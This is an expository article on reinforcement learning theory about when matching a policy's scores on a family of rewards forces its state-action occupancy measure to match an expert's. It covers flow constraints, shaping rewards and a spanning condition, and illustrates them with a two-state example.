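# When matching scores on a family of rewards forces matching state-action occupancy measures

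## Occupancy measures, scores and test families

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Each action brings a numerical reward and affects what the agent faces next. We can compare two policies by the total reward each earns or by how often each takes each action in each state of the environment. The table of those frequencies is the policy's state-action occupancy measure. Policies with equal occupancy measures always earn equal rewards. Policies with different occupancy measures can also earn the same total on a single reward function, but equal totals on every reward function in a rich enough family can force the occupancy measures to match.

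The question of how rich the family must be comes from apprenticeship learning, where a program learns a task by watching an expert, without access to the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions and lane position in driving. They looked for a policy whose expected feature totals are close to the expert's. If the weights are bounded, such a policy achieves nearly the expert's expected total on every reward in the class, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the reward from the class. Neither approach guarantees that the learner acts like the expert, and Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship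 Learning Using Linear Programming*, noted that the two policies can differ greatly. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered this a drawback, since a learner generally does not recover an expert-like policy if the class is too narrow. When they allowed every function of state and action, without penalty, their procedure reproduced the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

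Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that aim to match the expert's return without having to match the states it visits, which can be much easier. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme case in which the reward counts every answer to every question as correct, so any learner matches the demonstrator's reward. Matching the occupancy measure matters when the aim is to reproduce behaviour, or when the true reward may lie outside the class the designer wrote down.

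### A two-state environment

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a start distribution μ(s) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For now, both sets are finite. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function f(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. It is convenient to hold the rest of the environment fixed and let f vary.

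A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Policies here are stationary, meaning that these probabilities do not change with time. A policy is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The policy's return is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

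The running example has states 1 and 2 and the actions stay and switch. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and switch always moves it to the other state. The agent starts in each state with probability 1/2, and γ = 0.9.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). So ρ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs, and it has a concrete reading. Suppose that after every action the process halts with probability 1 − γ. Then ρ(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last pair before the halt. Summing ρ(s,a) over the actions gives the state occupancy, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits s.

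Syed and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon, leave out the factor 1 − γ, so the entries of their occupancy measures sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the running example. This choice makes no substantive difference.

Under the policy "always stay", the half of runs that start in state 1 remain there, so ρ(1,stay) = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …) = 0.5. By symmetry ρ(2,stay) = 0.5, and both switch entries are 0.

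Under "always switch" the state alternates. A run that starts in state 1 is in state 1 at even steps, which have a total weight of 0.1/(1 − 0.81), about 0.526. A run that starts in state 2 is in state 1 at odd steps, which have the remaining weight of about 0.474. The two starting states are equally likely, so ρ(1,switch) is the average of these weights, 0.5. Likewise ρ(2,switch) = 0.5, and both stay entries are 0. The two policies never take the same action in the same state, yet both have a state occupancy of one half in each state.

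### Scores are linear in the occupancy measure

The score of a policy on a reward f is the sum of ρ(s,a) f(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) prove in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that the score equals (1 − γ) times the return. The expected reward at step t is the sum over (s,a) of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) f(s,a). Weighting this by γᵗ and summing over t gives the return. Because f is bounded and γ is below 1, the two sums can be swapped, and the coefficient of f(s,a) is then ρ(s,a)/(1 − γ).

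A reward of 1 for staying, in either state, gives "always stay" a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and a score of 1. "Always switch" scores 0. A reward of 1 for being in state 1, whatever the action, gives both policies a score of 0.5.

The policy affects the score only through ρ. The score is linear in ρ but not in the policy, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others. For example, if the agent always stays in state 1 and stays in state 2 with probability p, its occupancy of state 2 is 0.05/(1 − 0.9p), which is 0.05 at p = 0, about 0.09 at p = 1/2 and 0.5 at p = 1. Most of the theory works with occupancy measures instead of policies because this makes a nonlinear problem linear.

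### Flow constraints and the polytope of valid measures

Not every probability distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure. An agent in the running example cannot spend all its time switching out of state 1, since it has to come back before it can switch out again. The flow constraints express this restriction, with one equation for each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′),

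where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). On the left is the state occupancy of s. On the right are the two ways of being in s, by starting there or by arriving from an earlier state-action pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equation as conservation of flow, with the discounted rate of entering a state equal to the rate of leaving it. To derive it, split the sum that defines ρ into its first term and the rest. The first term gives (1 − γ) μ(s). In each later term, the probability of being in s at step t is the sum over pairs of the probability of (s′,a′) at step t − 1 times P(s | s′,a′), and shifting the time index by one brings out the factor γ.

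For state 1 of the running example the constraint is

ρ(1,stay) + ρ(1,switch) = 0.05 + 0.9 × [ρ(1,stay) + ρ(2,switch)],

and the one for state 2 is its mirror image. Adding the constraints over all states shows that the entries of ρ sum to 1, so that condition needs no equation of its own.

The occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded convex body with flat sides, because they are defined by linear equations and the requirement that no entry be negative. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this polytope consists of all weighted averages of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, and that it lies in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. They write a randomising policy's occupancy measure as a weighted average of two others, one from a deterministic policy and one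 from a policy that randomises among fewer actions. Repeating this step leaves only deterministic policies.

Those deterministic measures are also exactly the corners, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows. If a deterministic policy's measure were an average of two others, both would have to be zero wherever it is zero. Both would then take the same actions in the states they visit, and all three would coincide. In the other direction, every corner is the unique best point for some reward, and every reward has a deterministic policy among its best. In the running example the dimension is 2, so the polytope is a quadrilateral in four-dimensional space, with these corners:

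| Policy | ρ(1,stay) | ρ(1,switch) | ρ(2,stay) | ρ(2,switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay in 1, switch in 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Switch in 1, stay in 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

### Recovering the policy

Every occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. Syed and colleagues prove the converse in their Theorem 2: every non-negative solution ρ is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, namely

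π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′),

with the sum over all actions a′.

For a fixed policy π, the proof uses a stricter system with one equation per state-action pair, in which ρ(s,a) must equal π(a|s) times the right-hand side of the flow constraint for s. The occupancy measure of π is the only solution. If two solutions differed by x, the sum of the absolute values of x would be at most γ times itself, so x must be zero. (Syed and colleagues state this step as a property of the system's matrix.) Any ρ that meets the flow constraints solves the stricter system for the policy π that the formula defines from ρ, so ρ is the occupancy measure of that π.

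The formula divides by the state occupancy of s, so it works only at states that the policy visits. At a state with zero occupancy, ρ does not determine how the policy chooses actions. Ho and Ermon restate the theorem as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which is correct only if every policy visits every state. The running example meets that condition because the uniform start gives each state an occupancy of at least 0.05.

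Averaging two policies' occupancy measures corresponds to choosing one of the policies at random before the run begins. If a fair coin chooses between "always stay" and "stay in 1, switch in 2", the resulting occupancy measure is the midpoint of two corners: 0.725 on (1,stay), 0.25 on (2,stay) and 0.025 on (2,switch). By the theorem, a stationary policy has this same measure, and the formula gives its probability of staying in state 2 as 0.25/0.275, or 10/11. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would have given 1/2 and a different occupancy measure.

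### Test families

A test family F is a finite or infinite set of reward functions used to compare policies. Two policies match on F if they have the same score on every f in F. The family separates occupancy measures if any two policies that match on F have the same occupancy measure. It pins down a given expert if every policy that matches the expert on F has the expert's occupancy measure. A family separates occupancy measures exactly when it pins down every possible expert, so pinning down a single expert is a weaker condition.

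The family containing only the reward of 1 for staying shows the difference. "Always stay" scores 1, which is impossible with any switching, so the family pins down that policy. It likewise pins down "always switch" by its score of 0. But "stay in 1, switch in 2" and "switch in 1, stay in 2" both score 0.95 while spending nearly all their time in different states, so the family does not separate.

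Apprenticeship learning often requires only that the learner do at least as well as the expert. This is equivalent to matching the expert's scores when F contains −f for every f in F, because a learner that does at least as well on both f and −f must do equally well on each. Syed and colleagues point out that a designer can always add the negatives, which at most doubles the number of rewards.

A family of constant functions cannot tell any policies apart, because a constant reward c gives every policy the score c. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses this case to argue that imitation needs a richer class. Another family contains one indicator reward for each state-action pair, worth 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. Its scores are the entries of ρ, so it separates in every finite environment, but it is larger than necessary. In the running example it has four members,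 while the valid occupancy measures fill only a two-dimensional region because the flow constraints remove the other two degrees of freedom. Whether a smaller family separates therefore depends on what its members span together with the rewards that give every policy the same score.

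## The exact condition in a finite environment

The span of a family F, written span(F), is the set of all finite weighted sums of its members. Scores are linear in the reward, so two policies that match on F also match on every reward in span(F). If F has full span, meaning span(F) contains every function of state and action, the policies match on the indicator of each state-action pair, so they have the same occupancy measure. This argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a family with full span separates in every environment with the same states and actions.

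### Imitation with unrestricted costs

Ho and Ermon's exact-imitation result, Corollary 3.2.1, uses a family of this kind. Their procedure first uses inverse reinforcement learning to pick a cost function c(s,a), a reward with its sign reversed, under which the expert does better than other policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy with low expected cost. Both steps include a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and the first step can also include a penalty that depends on c. The corollary covers the case where this penalty is constant, so every cost function is equally admissible. The resulting policy then has exactly the expert's occupancy measure, ρᴱ.

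The proof uses Lagrangian duality, a method that attaches a price to each constraint of an optimisation problem. Take the problem of finding the occupancy measure ρ with the highest entropy H(ρ), subject to ρ(s,a) = ρᴱ(s,a) for every pair. The answer is trivially ρᴱ, since nothing else meets the constraints. With a price c(s,a) on each constraint, the quantity to minimise over ρ becomes

−H(ρ) + Σ c(s,a) [ρ(s,a) − ρᴱ(s,a)].

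Inverse reinforcement learning maximises over c the minimum of this expression, so the cost it finds is an optimal set of Lagrange multipliers. The entropy is strictly concave in ρ, so only one ρ attains the minimum for that cost. Strong duality, which says that the dual problem and the original have the same optimal value, implies that this ρ is ρᴱ.

The corollary assumes that some cost attains the maximum. The cost −log πᴱ(a|s) does so if the expert takes every action with positive probability. With this cost, the expected cost minus the entropy is a weighted sum over states of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the probabilities agree. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same logarithmic reward to show that fitting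 a policy by maximum likelihood is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning.

With the entropy term, no finite cost makes a deterministic expert such as "always stay" optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this term keeps the optimum away from the boundary of the polytope, and "always stay" is a corner. The procedure can only approach such an expert as the costs grow. Even so, any policy that matches "always stay" on every indicator has the same occupancy measure as "always stay".

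The duality argument also imposes |S| redundant equalities out of |S||A|, because ρ and ρᴱ already satisfy the flow constraints. A family of rewards can therefore separate occupancy measures without spanning the full reward space.

### The difference space

Let ρ and ρ′ be the occupancy measures of two policies in the same environment, and let x = ρ − ρ′. Subtracting one set of flow constraints from the other cancels the start distribution and leaves, for each state s,

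Σₐ x(s,a) = γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The difference space K consists of all vectors x that satisfy these |S| equations. Their entries can be negative. Adding the equations over all states shows that the entries sum to γ times their own sum, which must therefore be zero.

K has dimension |S|(|A| − 1). There are |S||A| unknowns and |S| equations, so it is enough to show that the equations are linearly independent. Multiply the equation for each state s by a number φ(s), move everything to the left and add. The coefficient of x(s,a) in the result is

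φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) φ(s′).

Suppose all these coefficients are zero. Then, for every state s, φ(s) is γ times an average of values of φ. At a state where |φ(s)| is largest, this gives max|φ| ≤ γ max|φ|, and since γ is below 1, φ is zero everywhere. So no non-trivial combination of the equations vanishes, which means they are independent. As a check, an environment with one action per state has only one policy, and the formula correctly gives dimension 0.

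In the running example, list the entries of x in the order (1,stay), (1,switch), (2,stay), (2,switch), and write p for the entry of (1,switch) and q for that of (2,switch). The equation for state 1 is

x(1,stay) + p = 0.9 [x(1,stay) + q],

so x(1,stay) = 9q − 10p. By symmetry x(2,stay) = 9p − 10q. Every member of K therefore has the form

(9q − 10p, p, 9p − 10q, q),

and the vectors (−10, 1, 9, 0) and (9, 0, −10, 1) form a basis. The dimension is 2, as the formula requires. Going from "always stay" to "always switch" changes the occupancy measure by (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which is the case p = q = 0.5. The basis vector (−10, 1, 9, 0) has a simple reading too. If a policy switches out of state 1 more often but out of state 2 no more often than before, it must spend much more of its time in state 2.

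### Shaping rewards

The coefficients in the independence proof are themselves a reward function. For any function φ of the state, the reward

g(s,a) = φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) φ(s′)

is a shaping reward, and φ is its potential. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to modify a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare it to a conservative force in physics, where the work done between two points does not depend on the path. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

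φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) + γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂) + … = φ(s₀).

In the discounted total of g, everything cancels except φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. (Jenner and colleagues use the opposite sign for the potential and get −φ(s₀).) The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy scores (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) φ(s) on g. Jenner and colleagues also prove a converse for rewards on transitions: if the discounted total of every infinite run depends only on its starting state, the reward is a shaping reward.

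Looking at single decisions also shows why all policies have the same expected return under such a reward. An action in state s earns φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)] immediately, and the rest of the run adds γE[φ(s′)] on average, whatever the policy does later, so every action in s is worth φ(s). For problems with a finite time horizon, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that only shaping rewards make all actions equally good in every state under every policy.

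A reward f is orthogonal to a vector x if the sum of f(s,a) x(s,a) over all pairs is zero. The rewards orthogonal to all of K are exactly the shaping rewards. Every shaping reward g is orthogonal to K, because adding the equations of K with weights φ(s) gives Σ g(s,a) x(s,a) = 0 for every x in K. The rewards orthogonal to K form a space of dimension |S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|. The shaping rewards form a subspace of the same dimension, because the independence proof showed that only φ = 0 gives g = 0. The two spaces are therefore equal.

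Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this geometrically: the shaping rewards form an |S|-dimensional space perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. This space contains the constants, since the potential φ = c/(1 − γ) gives g = c everywhere. With more than one state, it also contains non-constant rewards. In the running example, the potential with φ(1) = 1 and φ(2) = 0 gives the reward (0.1, 1, 0, −0.9), which is 1 for switching out of state 1 and −0.9 for switching out of state 2. On this reward, "always stay" scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, "always switch" scores 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and "stay in 1, switch in 2" scores 0.095 − 0.045 = 0.05.

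Allowing rewards to also depend on the next state does not help. A reward R(s,a,s′) affects the score only through its average over s′, so rewards with the same average give the same score. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the dimensions spanned by changes that add a shaping term or redistribute reward among next states without altering the average. These account for |S||A|(|S| − 1) + |S| of the |S|²|A| dimensions, leaving |S|(|A| − 1), the dimension of K. With two states and two actions, 2 of the 8 dimensions remain.

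### The condition and its proof

Suppose every state is reachable, meaning some policy visits it with positive probability. (If γ = 0, only the possible starting states count as reachable.) Then F separates occupancy measures if and only if F and the shaping rewards together span the space of all functions on state-action pairs.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose two policies match on F, and let x be the difference between their occupancy measures. Because the scores match, x is orthogonal to span(F). It also lies in K, so it is orthogonal to every shaping reward. Under the condition, every function is the sum of a member of span(F) and a shaping reward, so x is orthogonal to every function, including itself, and must be zero. This half of the proof does not need reachability.

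For necessity, suppose that the combined span leaves out some function. Then some non-zero vector x is orthogonal to the whole span. Since x is orthogonal to the shaping rewards, it lies in K. Let ρ₀ be the occupancy measure of the policy that chooses uniformly at random among the actions. This policy has a positive probability of following any finite path that another policy could follow, so if every state is reachable, every entry of ρ₀ is positive. For a small enough ε > 0, the vector ρ₀ + εx then has no negative entries, and it satisfies the flow constraints because x is in K. By the theorem of Syed and colleagues, it is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. Because x is orthogonal to F, that policy matches the random one on all of F but has a different occupancy measure, so F does not separate.

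The construction gives explicit counterexamples. One uses a family of two rewards, one giving 1 for staying and the other giving 1 for switching. The vector (−19, 1, 19, −1) lies in K and is orthogonal to both rewards. The uniformly random policy has an occupancy of 0.25 on each pair, and adding 0.01 times the vector gives (0.06, 0.26, 0.44, 0.24). This is the occupancy measure of a policy that stays with probability 3/16 in state 1 and 11/17 in state 2. Both policies score 0.5 on each reward. The two rewards are linearly independent, but they add up to the constant 1, so the second is a linear combination of the first and the shaping rewards.

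By contrast, the indicators of (1,switch) and (2,switch) do separate. On a member of K, their values are p and q, and if both are zero the whole vector is zero. The spanning condition gives the same answer. Let g be the shaping reward (0.1, 1, 0, −0.9). Then

indicator of (1,stay) = 10g − 10 × indicator of (1,switch) + 9 × indicator of (2,switch),

and a mirror-image formula gives the indicator of (2,stay). Taking scores on both sides recovers the missing entry of the occupancy measure, ρ(1,stay) = 0.5 − 10ρ(1,switch) + 9ρ(2,switch). For "always switch" this is 0.5 − 5 + 4.5 = 0, as it should be.

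The same choice, which keeps the indicators of all actions but one in each state, works in any finite environment. Suppose x is in K and is zero on every state-action pair whose indicator is in this family. Its remaining entries, one per state, satisfy the equations of K on their own. The sum of their absolute values is therefore at most γ times itself, so they are also zero.

### Where reachability enters

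The necessity proof needs the occupancy measures to vary in every direction in K. Lemma A.8 of Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) establishes this differently, starting from the shaping rewards. Shaping rewards whose potential averages to zero over the start distribution give every policy a score of zero, and they form a space of dimension |S| − 1. So at most |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 occupancy measures can be linearly independent. The entries of every occupancy measure have the same non-zero sum, so the smallest affine space containing all the measures excludes the origin. Its dimension is therefore one less than that of their linear span, or at most |S|(|A| − 1).

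Their Lemma A.9 shows that the set of occupancy measures has this dimension. The policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), and if every state is reachable, different policies in this set have different occupancy measures. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. The occupancy measures of these policies therefore form an open subset of the flat space, so a small enough step from any of them in any direction of K gives another occupancy measure. The argument with ρ₀ + εx is more elementary because it uses the flow constraints instead of topology.

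*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that the polytope of occupancy measures has the same arrangement of corners, edges and faces as the set of policies. In the running example, the policies form a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of staying in each state, and the occupancy measures form a quadrilateral.

If some states are unreachable, the spanning condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Suppose the running example has a third state with zero starting probability, and both of its actions lead to state 1. No policy ever visits state 3, so every occupancy measure is zero there, and the indicators of (1,switch) and (2,switch) still separate occupancy measures. But the spanning condition fails, because there are now six state-action pairs, and the two indicators plus the three-dimensional space of shaping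 rewards span at most five dimensions.

The exact condition in this case also involves the null rewards, which are zero at every reachable state. F separates if and only if span(F), the shaping rewards and the null rewards together span all functions on state-action pairs. This follows from applying the original theorem to the reachable states, which form an environment of their own because no action leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one. The 2026 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has a similar extra term, because an expert's behaviour leaves open both a shaping reward and arbitrary changes to the reward on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

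Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, give a more general version of K for processes that eventually halt, allowing infinitely many states. For a given occupancy measure, they describe the directions within the face it generates in the set of occupancy measures. A direction must satisfy the flow equations without the start distribution, and its size must nowhere exceed some fixed multiple of the original measure. In a finite environment, the occupancy measure of the uniformly random policy generates the whole polytope. The size limit then only requires the entries at unreachable states to be zero, which leaves a space of dimension |A| − 1 times the number of reachable states.

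### Only the span matters

The condition depends on F only through its linear span, so the number of rewards in F and their scale don't matter. Multiplying every reward by one thousandth changes no exact match, though it does change how tightly a near-match in scores constrains the occupancy measures. The set of all rewards with values between 0 and 1 separates because it spans all reward functions. The family that gives any reward a for staying and any reward b for switching is also infinite, but it does not separate, because its members are all linear combinations of the staying and switching rewards from the failed example.

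Adding a shaping reward to a member of F doesn't change whether F separates either. Every reward f splits uniquely into a part k in K and a shaping reward, and the difference between two policies' scores on f depends only on k. So, if every state is reachable, F separates exactly when the K-parts of its members span K. For example, the reward for staying, (1, 0, 1, 0), is the sum of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which lies in K, and the constant 0.5. The reward for switching has the negative of the same K-part, so the two K-parts span only a line in the two-dimensional space K. Karwowski and colleagues use a projection of this kind to compare rewards, and prove that the angle between two projected rewards is zero exactly when the original rewards rank all policies in the same order.

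The shaping rewards depend on the transition probabilities and on γ, so a family without full span may separate in one environment and fail in another. For example, the family consisting of a reward of 1 for being in state 1 and the reward for staying separates in the running example, because on a member of K the two rewards take the values 9(q − p) and −(p + q), which are both zero only if p = q = 0. The same family fails if both actions leave the agent where it is. The policy that chooses "stay" in state 1 and "switch" in state 2 then scores 0.5 on each reward, and so does the policy that does the reverse, although the two never choose the same action in the same state. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can rely on full span, or on a family such as the indicators of all actions but one.

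### Doing at least as well as the expert

Suppose the learner only has to score at least as well as the expert on every reward in F. If F contains the negative of each of its members, the learner must still match the expert's score on every reward, so the spanning condition applies unchanged. Without the negatives, the requirement can be much weaker.

Ho and Ermon contrast two classes of cost built from features f₁, …, f_d. Abbeel and Ng allow any weights whose squares sum to at most 1, including negative weights. The learner's largest excess cost relative to the expert in this class is the Euclidean distance between their feature totals, which is zero only if all the totals match. Syed and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to 1. The largest excess cost is then the largest excess on any single feature, which is negative if the learner's total is lower than the expert's on every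 feature. Minimising it therefore does not force the learner to match the expert's totals.

In the running example, the indicators of (1,switch) and (2,switch) separate occupancy measures under two-sided matching. However, an expert that always stays scores 0 on both, so every policy does at least as well, including "always switch", which scores 0.5 on both.

A one-sided comparison can also force matching when F does not contain the negatives of its members. Suppose F is finite and some weighted sum of its members, with strictly positive weights, is a shaping reward. If the learner scores at least as well as the expert on each member, all the score differences are non-negative. Their weighted sum is the difference between the two scores on a shaping reward, which is zero. Since the weights are positive, each difference must be zero. The four indicators in the running example satisfy this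 condition because they sum to the constant 1. A learner whose occupancy is at least the expert's on every pair must have the same occupancy measure, since both sets of entries sum to 1. Three rewards are also enough, because the reward for staying and the two switch indicators also sum to 1.

This positive-weight condition is also necessary when the expert takes every action with positive probability and every state is reachable. By Stiemke's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, if no such weighted sum exists, then some x in K has a non-negative value on every member of F and a positive value on at least one. The expert's occupancy measure has only positive entries, so adding a small multiple of x gives another valid occupancy measure, which scores at least as high as the expert's on every member of F and higher on at least one.

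A weaker condition can suffice for an expert on the boundary of the polytope, because the learner's entries cannot fall below zero where the expert's are already zero. "Always switch" is the only policy that scores at least 0.5 on both switch indicators, so the one-sided comparison forces equality for this expert. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same geometry in terms of rewards. Without an entropy term, an occupancy measure in the interior of the polytope is optimal only for shaping rewards. On the boundary, each zero entry adds a direction in which the reward can vary.

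Ho and Ermon remark that doing better than the expert on a whole class of costs need not make the learner equal to the expert unless the class contains the expert's true cost. Without the entropy term, including the true cost guarantees equality only if the expert's occupancy measure is the unique optimum for that cost. Otherwise, the learner can do as well as the expert by following a different optimal policy.

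## Separating all policies and pinning down one expert

The spanning condition determines whether a family of rewards distinguishes every pair of policies. An imitation learner has only one expert to copy, so it often needs only a family that distinguishes that expert from every other policy.

### One reward for a deterministic expert

For any deterministic expert, there is a single reward on which only policies with the expert's occupancy measure can match its score. Let this reward e(s,a) be 1 if a is the expert's action in state s, and 0 otherwise. The expert receives 1 at every step, and the entries of an occupancy measure sum to 1, so its score is 1. Another policy can score 1 only if its occupancy measure is zero wherever e is 0, which means it takes the expert's action in every state it visits. Since both policies start from the same state distribution, they also have the same state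 distribution at every later step, and therefore the same occupancy measure.

By the earlier result, every corner of the polytope is the unique best point for some reward, and this construction gives such a reward explicitly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses nearly the same construction, with a reward of 0 for approved actions and −1 for all others. The optimal policies are then exactly those that choose only approved actions, so if each state has one approved action, there is only one optimal policy.

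When the polytope has two or more dimensions, a single reward can pin down an expert only if the expert is the unique best or unique worst policy under that reward, counting policies with the same occupancy measure as one. If some policies score higher than the expert and others score lower, the occupancy measures with the expert's score form a slice through the interior of the polytope, and this slice contains more than one point.

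The restriction is needed because policies can randomise. In the running example, a reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and 0.5 for staying in state 2 gives the four deterministic policies the scores 0.75, 0, 0.95 and 0.475. These scores all differ, but some randomising policy that never stays in state 2 also scores 0.75, the same as "always stay". *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives a larger case in which 2ᵐ deterministic policies all have different expected totals, because each subset of m binary choices has its own binary sum. Different totals for the deterministic policies are not enough to pin down each one among all policies.

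### The condition for any expert

Let ρᴱ be the expert's occupancy measure. A family F pins down the expert if and only if K contains no non-zero vector x that is orthogonal to F and non-negative wherever ρᴱ is zero.

If another policy with occupancy measure ρ matches the expert on F, then x = ρ − ρᴱ is such a vector, because it lies in K, is orthogonal to F, and is nonnegative where ρᴱ is zero, since it equals ρ there. Conversely, given such an x, a small step from ρᴱ in the direction x gives the occupancy measure of a different policy that matches the expert on F, as in the proof for all pairs.

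If an expert visits every state and takes every action with positive probability, its occupancy measure has no zero entries, so the sign requirement disappears. The remaining condition is that no non-zero x in K is orthogonal to F, which is the condition for separating all pairs. Such an expert is therefore the hardest to pin down. For example, if every state is reachable and F pins down the uniformly random policy, then F pins down every expert.

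In the running example, every state-only reward is a combination of a constant and the reward of 1 for being in state 1. Under each of these rewards, "always stay" and "always switch" get the same score. But on the reward for being in state 1, the expert who stays in state 1 and switches in state 2 scores 0.95, and no other occupancy measure reaches that score. By the flow constraint for state 1, a policy's score is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the sum of ρ(1,stay) and ρ(2,switch). That sum is at most 1, so the score is at most 0.95, with equality only when all the weight is on (1,stay) and (2,switch), the expert's own pairs. The sum is also the score on the expert's reward e, so the state-only reward is 0.9e plus a shaping reward. It therefore pins down this expert for the same reason that e does, even though it doesn't depend on actions.

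The general condition gives the same answer. On a member (9q − 10p, p, 9p − 10q, q) of K, the state-1 reward is 9(q − p), so orthogonality requires p = q. This expert's zero entries are (1,switch) and (2,stay), which require p ≥ 0 and 9p − 10q ≥ 0. With p = q, the second inequality becomes −p ≥ 0, so p and q are both zero. For "always stay", the zero entries require only p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0. This allows p = q = 0.5, which changes the occupancy measure of "always stay" into that of "always switch".

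### Pinning down and unique optima

F pins down a deterministic expert exactly when some weighted sum of its members, with weights of either sign, has the expert's occupancy measure as its unique optimum. A larger family can pin down more experts, but matching the score on one such weighted sum is still enough for each deterministic expert.

To prove this, we list the scores on finitely many rewards that span the same space as F, which turns each occupancy measure into a point with one coordinate per reward. As *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* describes for problems with a finite horizon, these points form a polytope that is a projection of the original one. If F pins down the expert, the expert's point must be a corner of the projection. Otherwise it would be the midpoint of two other score points, and the midpoint of two occupancy measures with those scores would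 have the expert's scores. That midpoint would then be ρᴱ by assumption, which is impossible because ρᴱ is a corner of the original polytope. Since the expert's score point is a corner, some weighting of the coordinates has its unique maximum there, and the same weighting of the rewards has its unique optimum at ρᴱ. The converse holds because a policy that matches the expert on F also matches its score on the weighted sum, where ρᴱ is the only optimum.

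For the state-1 reward, the projection is the interval from 0.05 to 0.95. One deterministic policy gives each endpoint, and the other two both give 0.5.

A linear program can carry out this test. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives one that finds a reward making a chosen set of policies strictly better than all others, or reports that no such reward exists. It compares the chosen policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state, because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state. If the expert visits every state, restricting the program to weighted sums of the rewards in F shows whether F pins the expert down. For the expert who scores 0.95, the program needs to compare only "always stay" and "always switch", which both score 0.5.

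### Experts who randomise

No single reward makes a randomising expert uniquely optimal. The expert's occupancy measure is an average of those of deterministic policies, so if the expert attains the highest score, they all do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that one reward with a minimum score can admit a finite set of good policies and exclude a finite set of bad ones exactly when the convex hulls of their occupancy measures do not meet. A randomising expert's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the deterministic policies' measures, so no single reward with a minimum score can admit the expert and exclude all the deterministic policies.

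Several rewards can still pin such an expert down, and the number needed depends on how much it randomises. Let d be the number of actions the expert takes beyond the first in each state it visits, summed over those states. If every state is reachable and d is smaller than the dimension of K, the smallest family of rewards that pins down the expert has d + 1 members.

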